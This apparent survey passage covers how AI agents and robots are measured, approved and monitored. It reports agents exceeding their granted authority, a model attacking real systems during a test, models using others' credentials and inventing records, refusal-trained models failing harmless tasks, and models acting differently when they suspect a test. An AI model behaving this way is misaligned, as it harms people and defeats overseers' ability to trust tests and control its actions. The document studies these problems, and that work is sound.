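$$C(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ accomplishes the user's intent}]$$

$$R(a) = \mathbf{1}[\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A]$$

$$B(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ does not follow injected instructions}]$$

Each condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The restraint condition, $R$, requires the authority that the action uses, $\text{auth}(a)$, to lie within the authority $A$ that the user granted. The action is aligned only if all three conditions hold.

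Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete three old drafts from one folder.

| What the assistant does | Does the task | Stays within its authority | Ignores injected instructions | Verdict of a refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them with access to that folder only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Deletes them with access to the whole account | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |
| Refuses | No | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

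A refusal score depends only on whether the request was harmful and whether the agent refused, so it can't separate the first two rows or measure restraint, however many requests the test contains. This matters in practice because, in research that Li and Zhao cite, agents kept to the minimum necessary authority from start to finish on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. One reason was that tools with broad access often need less information to run, which makes them easier to use.

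Training a model to refuse can also backfire. Li and Zhao describe a model trained to reject injected instructions (commands hidden in material the agent reads). It deleted accounts in 78% of the attacks in a set that lacked the usual warning words, while the original model refused the example they quote. On harmless tasks, models trained this way failed at the first step 47% to 77% of the time, compared with 3% for the original.

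Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because what the model reads doesn't include what the user authorised. That seems too strong, since a developer can often add this information in writing. In the Siren test, adding six rules and a description of the sandbox to the agents' instructions reduced how often they went outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Shen's agents also adapted when their written permissions changed.

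But even with written rules, Mythos 5 went outside its authority in nearly a quarter of cases. This supports Li and Zhao's recommendation to use a separate program that compares each action with the authority granted, then permits it, narrows it or asks a person. The program needs a precise statement of that authority, which is hard to write for an open-ended task such as "sort out my email".

### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

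Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language and use a general-purpose model to plan and act. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides misalignment in these robots into three types.

Reasoning misalignment is a fault in the plan. For example, a robot may plan to turn off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. The fault exists even if the robot never acts on the plan.

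Action misalignment occurs when the plan is sound but the movement is faulty. For example, a robot that plans to pick up a bag of crisps may grip it so hard that it crushes them.

Reasoning–action misalignment is a conflict between a robot's reasoning and its actions. The robot may state a sensible plan and then do something else, or do the right thing for the wrong reason, like the delivery robot that avoided wet corridors because it mistook them for narrow ones.

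Separate tests of an agent's plans and its movements can both miss a conflict between the two. Suppose a delivery robot announces the right one of two routes on 90 trips out of 100, and takes the right one on 90. Its announcements and actions might match on every trip or conflict on as many as 20, so the assessor has to compare them trip by trip. This matters most if people rely on the announced plan to stop the robot in time. Mythos 5 showed a similar conflict in software. It often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

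*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* is a taxonomy and research agenda, and gives no rate or pass mark for the three types. *RobotValues* tests planning, and found that robot planners struggled to follow instructions to change their priorities. An assessor would still have to run the robot to find out whether it crushes the crisps.

### Agents that suspect a test

Every measurement of behaviour assumes that an agent acts in a test as it would in use. This may not hold if the agent can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that they could already tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of an older open model.

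Newer models often recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the institute's pre-release test. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or acted on the possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic, which examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit records.

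An agent's statements are a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of tests and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in a share $s$ of runs and misbehaves in a share $m$ of all runs, its rate when unsuspecting is

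$$\frac{m}{1-s}$$

In the Siren test, the highest misuse rate among the recent models was 1.6%, and none of them mentioned the possibility of a test in more than 67% of scenarios. If misuse occurred only when an agent didn't suspect a test, these two figures would imply a misuse rate of 4.8% for an unsuspecting agent. With suspicion in 96% of runs, the same 1.6% would imply a rate of 40%. Both estimates are pessimistic, and the Siren researchers don't know how much of the recent models' restraint comes from suspicion and how much from training.

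An agent can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the exercise, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation.

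The evidence from other models is also mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and that raising it had the opposite effect. By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about how they were being tested but respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests could rank models even though the rates they measured differed from those in use.

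Testers have several partial remedies for models recognizing tests. They make test environments more realistic, although a setting that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed and simulates the responses of any tools they use, but inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test. In one audit, Anthropic selected its main case studies from runs where the model didn't mention a test, but called this far from enough. The gap between 80% and 2.3% for Opus 4.6 supports that judgment.

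Testers also compare test results with behaviour in real use, which avoids the artificial setting of a test but can miss rare failures. OpenAI also uses auditor agents that change tasks and settings to provoke misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is hard to interpret. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Claude models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. Misbehaviour is easier to use as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat it as an important sign of misalignment even if the agent reasoned that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about people who were real.

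## When does a measured gap justify letting a system operate?

Suppose a hospital wants to let the delivery robot work on its ground floor, where one route crosses a loading bay full of forklifts. The developer reports a normalised regret of 0.05. The hospital can't approve or reject the robot on that figure alone, because nothing connects it to the chance that someone gets hurt. The decision needs several more steps, which the hospital might fill in like this:

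| Step | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| A measure | The share of trips on which the robot enters the bay |
| A bound on harm | At most 1 in 500 of those trips injures someone |
| Operating conditions | Ground floor, at night, parcels only |
| A threshold | No more than one trip through the bay a year |
| A confidence level | 95% |
| Someone entitled to accept the remaining risk | A safety committee that includes patients and bay staff |

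If all of this holds, the robot will injure someone in the bay at most about once in 500 years. Only the first row describes the robot, while the others depend on the building, the evidence and the people. A mistake in any of those other rows can make a good measurement useless.

### How far each measure gets

| Measure | What a good result supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between reward functions | A limit on regret in one environment | The true reward, and a limit tight enough to use |
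| Agreement with people's rankings | The reward orders the sampled trips as people do | How much each reversed pair matters |
| Short alignment test | Good choices in the environments that the test covers | Assurance that the agent is rational and answers honestly |
| A robot's bound on its own regret | Low regret with a stated probability | Assurance that the true reward is among the candidates |
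| Users' ratings | Users approve of what they saw | What the robot did out of sight |
| Conflict between the agent's goal and people's | Few people want something incompatible | How badly a conflict could hurt them |
| Certificate from random requirements | The agent violates few requirements | A list of requirements that covers the real hazards |
| Misbehaviour rate | Misbehaviour is rare under test | Evidence that it is equally rare in use |

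The robot's own regret bound covers the most steps, because it comes with a threshold and a probability. But regret combines every kind of harm into one number. An average regret of 3 could mean that the robot takes the wet corridor on every trip, or that it takes the dry route on 97% of trips and drives among the forklifts in the bay on the other 3%, which is six times a day at 200 trips a day. A hospital might tolerate the wet corridor but would certainly object to the forklifts, so it needs a separate figure for each serious harm.

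*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) is an early proposal for basing a robot's operating conditions directly on a measurement. Human auditors would mark each stretch of the robot's behaviour as acceptable or not. The robot would then come with a specification sheet listing the acceptable share for each task, such as 0.87 for one and 0.52 for another, and its user would decide where to use it. This is better than a single score for the whole robot, but the share counts a spilled drink and a broken wrist equally. The user must also choose the threshold, and may know little about how the auditors reached their verdicts. Bharadhwaj acknowledged that the scheme was not yet practical, partly because it also needs people to supervise training for hours or days.

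A misbehaviour rate is more closely related to harm than a regret figure is, but it depends on who designed the test. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on "a set of evals someone built". Minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the result.

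### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot has never entered the bay in $n$ trips. If it enters with probability $p$ on each trip, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trips | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
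|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.010% |

If the true rate were above the limit, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a record this good. As with the certificate from random requirements, this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit.

The hospital's threshold takes a lot of testing to verify. The robot makes 200 trips a day, or 73,000 a year, so one trip through the bay each year is a rate of 1 in 73,000. Showing that the rate is no higher takes about 219,000 trips in a row that avoid the bay, or three years of work. In general, showing that something happens less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without it happening. Ten robots with the same software could finish in under four months.

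The hospital could also test the robot where it is most likely to fail. Suppose the robot is at risk of using the bay only when cleaners have closed the other routes, which happens on 1% of trips, or 730 a year. About 2,190 trips with the other routes closed, and none through the bay, would then be enough. This saves a lot of time, but only if the hospital is right about when the risk arises. The hospital could instead lock the bay door, which makes the robot's preferences about the bay irrelevant.

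The calculation assumes that the trips are independent. Suppose 3,000 clean runs come from 25 scenarios repeated 120 times each, and each scenario either always provokes the failure or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the test has only 25 independent results, and up to 11% of the scenarios that the agent will meet could provoke the failure.

Missed failures also loosen the limit. If the assessor notices only half of the failures, 3,000 runs with no observed failures support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Even a careful developer can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.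 The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second search is better evidence that no incidents remain undiscovered, but its rate is close to meaningless as a measure of the models because an incident was impossible in a huge number of those transcripts. A useful rate includes only the runs in which the agent had an opportunity to do the harm.

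### What a passed test shows

An alignment test or audit gives a verdict on an agent, not a rate, and what a pass is worth depends partly on the mix of candidates. Let $m$ be the share of candidates that are misaligned, $s$ the share of aligned agents that pass, and $f$ the false-pass rate. Among the agents that pass, the share that are misaligned is

$$\frac{m f}{m f + (1-m)\,s}$$

The table assumes that 95% of aligned agents pass.

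| Misaligned candidates | False-pass rate 5% | False-pass rate 50% | False-pass rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 34.5% | 51.3% |

In the last column, the test is slightly harmful because it rejects some aligned agents and no misaligned ones. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them moves the false-pass rate towards the value in this column, however well the test worked on earlier agents.

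Assessors can estimate the false-pass rate by testing agents with planted faults. The best tools in the AuditBench experiment had a false-pass rate of 42%, and the rate may be higher for faults that arise by accident. Nobody knows what share of new agents is misaligned, so an assessor should calculate the result for several plausible values.

A second test helps only if it catches misaligned agents that the first one missed. If 10% of agents are misaligned and the first test wrongly passes half of them, a second, independent test with the same error rates lowers the misaligned share of passing agents from 5.5% to 3.0%. If the same misaligned agents pass both tests, that share rises slightly, to 5.8%. Adding a test that doesn't depend on the agent's own statements is therefore more useful than adding several that do.

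Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that operating an aligned agent brings a benefit $B$ and operating a misaligned one brings a harm $H$. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is misaligned, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the limit is about 2%, so an agent from the 0.6% group is acceptable and one from the 5.5% group is not. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, neither is acceptable. The formula is a reasonable starting point when the same people get the benefit and bear the harm. But in the hospital, faster deliveries mostly benefit management, while patients and bay staff would suffer most of the injuries.

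### Driving, where real exposure data exist

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to complete every step. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time. By the calculation above, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

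The cars have since collected many of those miles by carrying passengers. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2025 the fleet had covered 127 million miles.

This is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company itself. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, 127 million miles would only show that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate that RAND used. An assessor can reasonably infer that a car that causes few serious injuries will also cause few deaths, but this has not been measured.

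A low average injury rate also didn't rule out a specific fault. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Those errors hardly affect the injury rate, but they break a rule people care about a great deal. A separate requirement for school buses would have caught them.

Driving data can support every step of the decision to let self-driving cars operate, without any measure of alignment. Harm is measured directly in named cities and compared with the harm human drivers cause. The number of miles driven determines how much confidence the comparison deserves, and public authorities decide whether the cars may run. It took years to reach this point, and human safety drivers took the first risks by sitting ready to brake. That approach won't work where the first failure could be a catastrophe or where a person can't intervene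 in time. The evidence also applies strictly only to the software versions that drove those miles, so a major update weakens it.

### What laws and standards require

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make this kind of decision. They must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after safety measures are in place. Assessing each hazard separately is sensible because it prevents the delivery robot's 95 dry trips from offsetting its five wet ones.

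*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "acceptable". NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework does not define it either. The framework asks organisations to document residual risk, tell affected people about it, monitor it and compare it with a stated tolerance, but it leaves organisations, communities and regulators to set that tolerance.

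Article 9 also requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. A provider could use a regret bound or a misbehaviour rate as one of these metrics, but the Act doesn't specify any measure of alignment or a threshold for one.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly,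 though separate provisions apply to public authorities.

The high-risk duties probably won't apply directly to the delivery robot, because the same amendment removed machinery from the part of the Act that imposes them. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt all regulated products, on the grounds that existing safety law already covered them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the EU's Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules for AI. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add such rules. The duties never applied directly to cars, because the EU regulates cars through vehicle approval.

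Technical standards for robots concentrate on physical hazards. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, calls for a risk assessment and for safety functions, such as protective stops and limits on speed and force, that work regardless of the robot's objective. This approach protects people from a robot with a bad objective as well as from a broken robot, as long as the harm is physical and stopping the robot prevents it.

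This approach is harder to apply to humanoid robots because a robot that has to balance may fall on someone when its power is cut. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is more open to other kinds of evidence. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its intended setting. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark. A developer could use an alignment test in the argument, but would have to explain why passing it implies less harm on the road. None of these laws and standards accepts a measure of alignment as sufficient evidence, but they allow one as part of a larger case.

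### Accepting some misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues try to supply the missing definition of "acceptable". They argue that robots that keep learning after release can never be fully aligned, for several reasons. Whoever selects the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values is vague, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach or encode their full complexity. They conclude that developers should ask under what conditions the remaining misalignment is acceptable, as well as trying to minimise it.

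Van Lier and colleagues call a residual risk acceptable if it meets three conditions. Their analogy is a playground. Children will fall whatever the designers do, so the designers limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground beneath it.

The risk must be limited. It depends on the probability and severity of harm, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible, what resources the system controls, and whether small risks could add up. A frequent failure can be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair. Low probability alone does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. This standard is stricter than the expected-benefit formula.

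The risk must also be justified, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so their use of it doesn't show that the risk is justified. Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision because hazards can change. Some playground equipment now gets hot enough to burn children, a hazard its original assessors had less reason to consider.

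The paper turns these conditions into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers make the robot reliable and its appearance honest about its abilities | It has no decorative eyes that suggest it can see wet floors |
| Context alignment | Experts on the setting list possible incidents and judge how likely and severe they are | The list includes the loading bay, and the hospital locks the door |
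| Normative alignment | An organisation introduces the robot gradually and rules out unwanted behaviour | It works in one corridor at night, then in more corridors, then by day |
| Individual alignment | Private users get the robot, which may learn only within the limits set earlier | A version for homes, with insurance and a way to withdraw faulty units |

At the second stage, the experts can accept the risk, reject it, or send the robot back for the developers to reduce it. They can also adapt the surroundings to the robot, but only if the robot is the best option for the job and the job is worth doing there. Otherwise the hospital's staff would have to adapt to a machine that does the work worse than they did.

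The case against maximising alignment is partly convincing. A closer match doesn't always mean safer behaviour. The delivery robot with a penalty of 1.9 per wet patch is almost as close to its user's reward as one with a penalty of 2.1, but only the first takes the wrong route. Maximising also sets no threshold for release. A developer who has used every available method has made the robot as aligned as possible, but it may still be too dangerous to release. Van Lier and colleagues' conditions would then require the developer to narrow the robot's operating conditions or not release it.

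A smaller gap can still be valuable even though perfect alignment is impossible. Experts can only guard against the hazards they have thought of, so in a situation that nobody listed, the robot's objective may be the main safeguard against harm. Under the framework, developers should also align the system as far as reasonably possible at each stage. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when to stop reducing the gap, and acceptability seems the better rule for that.

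Staged introduction gives limited protection against rare harms. If the robot completes 500 trips in the first corridor without a failure, the hospital can only conclude that failures occur on fewer than about 0.6% of trips. That bound is too weak to justify moving to a busier corridor unless something else, such as a speed limit, keeps the harm small. The framework doesn't give a number of trips, a confidence level or a test for whether a risk is "credibly limited", so different hospitals could apply it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

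The framework also relies on people being able to anticipate what a robot can and can't do. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals, whose behaviour is unpredictable but limited by their bodies, past learning and surroundings. People live safely with dogs without giving them human values. The comparison works reasonably well for a wheeled robot that can't climb stairs, but less well for a software agent that can write new programs and use other people's accounts. The paper leaves agents built on language models to future work.

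### A low rating because capabilities were limited

A developer can argue that a system is safe to operate because its abilities are limited, as Anthropic did in assessing its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

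Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may be better at acting covertly than expected, may change suddenly as they grow, or may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

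Unnoticed misalignment is rated "very unlikely", but each of the four arguments behind that rating supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of severe hidden misalignment and has three pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the model is sound. If the pieces are independent, the chance falls to 0.9%. If all three would look equally good for a model that merely behaves well under observation, they count as one piece, and the chance falls only to 7.7%. An outside reviewer would therefore want to know what the lines of evidence have in common.

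METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

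If the methods would have produced a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low, the rating adds little to what people believed before. The last column of the table of passed tests shows this case, where every misaligned agent passes. The reviewers still had a reason to agree, based on what the models couldn't do. That reason no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, even if the new model is just as well aligned.

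A developer who relies on a system's limited capabilities therefore needs a reliable warning before those limits disappear. Getting such a warning has proved difficult for a related risk, that of AI systems automating research. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. The August report rated it "low", but rud.is notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use as a warning if the developer and its reviewer can't agree on whether a model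 has crossed it.

The two 2026 reviews of the August report also differed in how much the reviewers could check. The October reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the November review, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

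Anthropic decided to keep using the models, and METR could only comment afterwards. By van Lier and colleagues' standard, publishing the report and an outside review helps justify the risk. But the people who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe are outside the company and had no part in accepting the risk.

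## How can the judgement be kept current once the system is in use?

An approval depends on measurements of one version of a system, in particular places and among particular people. The delivery robot's approval can therefore go out of date when those places or people change, even if the robot stays the same.

### Why a measurement expires

In the building with a 3-minute wet route and a 7-minute dry one, a robot that treats each wet patch as a 3-minute delay chooses correctly for a user who does the same. If that user later needs crutches, and a wet patch becomes as bad as a 5-minute delay, the robot's regret per trip rises from 0 to 1.

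People also adapt to a robot. The hospital accepted one trip a year through the loading bay because at most 1 in 500 such trips would injure someone. Suppose that figure assumed the bay staff look out for the robot. If they stop looking after months without an incident, and 1 in 100 trips now causes an injury, the hospital should expect an injury every 100 years instead of at most one every 500.

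Saisubramanian adds that agents can produce new undesirable effects when they start work in a new area or receive an update meant to improve them. Each update also restarts the count towards the 219,000 clean trips that the hospital needs. With monthly updates, each version makes only about 6,000 trips. Even if all of them are clean, the hospital can only rule out rates above about 36 bay trips a year. It would have to update less often, collect evidence on each version elsewhere, or show that an update can't affect the choice of route.

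Even updates based on users' own corrections can make a robot perform worse. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a study in which 12 people corrected a simulated robot arm several times in a row. The paper's method kept performing well after it had learned what the person wanted, but the other methods tested got worse as irrelevant features accumulated in their rewards.

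### Side effects that appear only in use

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its model of the world leaves out. The standard example in Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Designers can't list all such effects in advance, because they depend on where the agent operates and what its users will tolerate. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a self-driving car whose model didn't include the option of edging forward to startle birds off the road. Its developers added this later.

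Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein first described their method for reducing an agent's negative side effects in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020). The agent collects feedback on its side effects, fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations nobody has rated, and plans again with that penalty included. The form of feedback affects what the agent can learn.

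| Feedback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | A person gives a number for randomly chosen actions | People can rarely supply accurate numbers |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | The agent can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Corrections | A person watches and steps in with a better action | It takes constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | A person shows whole trips | The agent learns nothing about places the trips miss |
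| Exploration | The agent tries actions, ideally in a simulator | A designer still has to set the penalties |

Corrections and demonstrations can also teach the agent false penalties, because it treats every action the person didn't choose as unacceptable. If two corridors are equally good and the person demonstrates one, the agent learns to avoid the other.

The planner ranks the two objectives. It looks for the policy with the smallest side-effect penalty $N(\pi)$ among those that do the assigned task almost as well as possible:

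$$\min_\pi N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^* - V_1(\pi) \le \delta$$

$V_1$ is the expected return on the task, $V_1^*$ is the best achievable return, and $\delta$ is the slack, the amount of task performance the user will give up. The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and taking the difference between the two best returns. If the delivery robot's task is only to arrive quickly, and wet floors are the side effect, the slack is the 2 extra minutes of route B. If no harmless route exists, the user has to choose the slack.

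The planning method that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on limits the loss at each decision to $(1-\gamma)\delta$, which is a twentieth of the slack at their discount factor of 0.95. The delivery robot would lose both of B's extra minutes at the first junction, so a slack of 2 minutes would not let it take B. An assessor should therefore check which route the robot takes as well as the slack setting.

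The method was tested on simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, each on a 15-by-15 grid. In the driving task, driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. When the feedback was exact penalties or strict approval, about 500 random queries were enough to reduce the side effects substantially. The agent learned less well when its description of the world left out puddles and pedestrians, the same missing-feature problem that affects reward learning.

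A follow-up by Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, reports how avoiding side effects affects task cost. The robot chooses where to ask for feedback and in which form, and adds the learned penalty to the task's cost instead of ranking one above the other. The table gives the average cost of completing the task.

| Agent | City navigation | Box pushing |
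|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Learns to avoid them | 49.2 | 46.2 |
| Knows every penalty in advance | 51.4 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't substantially affect task performance, but a 36% increase in navigation seems large for a delivery robot. The figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 13.7. The feedback was simulated, and the method assumes that people answer immediately and correctly.

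Ranking the task above side effects makes sense when the side effect is a dirty rug, but not when it is an injury. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are not safety-critical and say the order may have to change for safety-critical ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) provides learning algorithms for ranked objectives and uses them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

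People can also change the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. In a second box-pushing experiment, a simulated designer could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After watching at most five of the agent's trips, the designer could pick a change that prevented the side effects without altering the agent's route. This works even when the agent has no harmless route, but a change that suits one robot may get in the way of another.

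### A second decision process that watches the first

Collecting human feedback from scratch in every new area would be impractical, so some researchers have the system monitor itself. Saisubramanian summarises a 2022 method, developed with Justin Svegliato and others, in which a second decision process watches the one that performs the task. When the second process detects a safety violation, it chooses an action that recovers quickly and interferes as little as possible with the task. An earlier paper by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, describes a similar system that alternates between a central decision process and exception handlers.

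For example, a monitor could slow the delivery robot when its wheels slip, even if the camera missed the wet patch. Aircraft collision avoidance uses a related design called run-time assurance, in which a simpler backup system can override the main controller. This helps when software changes often, because engineers don't have to repeat a costly verification of the whole controller after each update.

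Saisubramanian is extending self-monitoring to several agents at once. Two robots might each be harmless in a corridor but block it when they meet. The monitor estimates the penalty for their joint behaviour and divides it between them, so that each can plan separately.

A monitor of this type can only catch what it was designed to treat as a violation. If its definition of a violation leaves out wet floors, it will not stop a robot with a penalty of 0.5 from taking route A.

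### Asking for help under calibrated uncertainty

A robot can also hand a decision back to a person when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed". The model then assigns each option a probability. The robot keeps the options above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

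A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. The developers collect $N$ example situations and label the right option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the acceptable error rate is $\epsilon$, the cutoff $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

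Suppose a hospital labels 19 examples and accepts an error rate of 15%. Then $k$ is 17. If the 17th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. When told to "take this to the nurse", it gives the ward desk a probability of 0.48 and the staff room 0.34. Both are above 0.30, so it asks which one is meant. If it had given the ward desk 0.81, that would have been the only option left, and the robot would have gone there without asking.

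The guarantee is that the right option is in the kept set $C(x)$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

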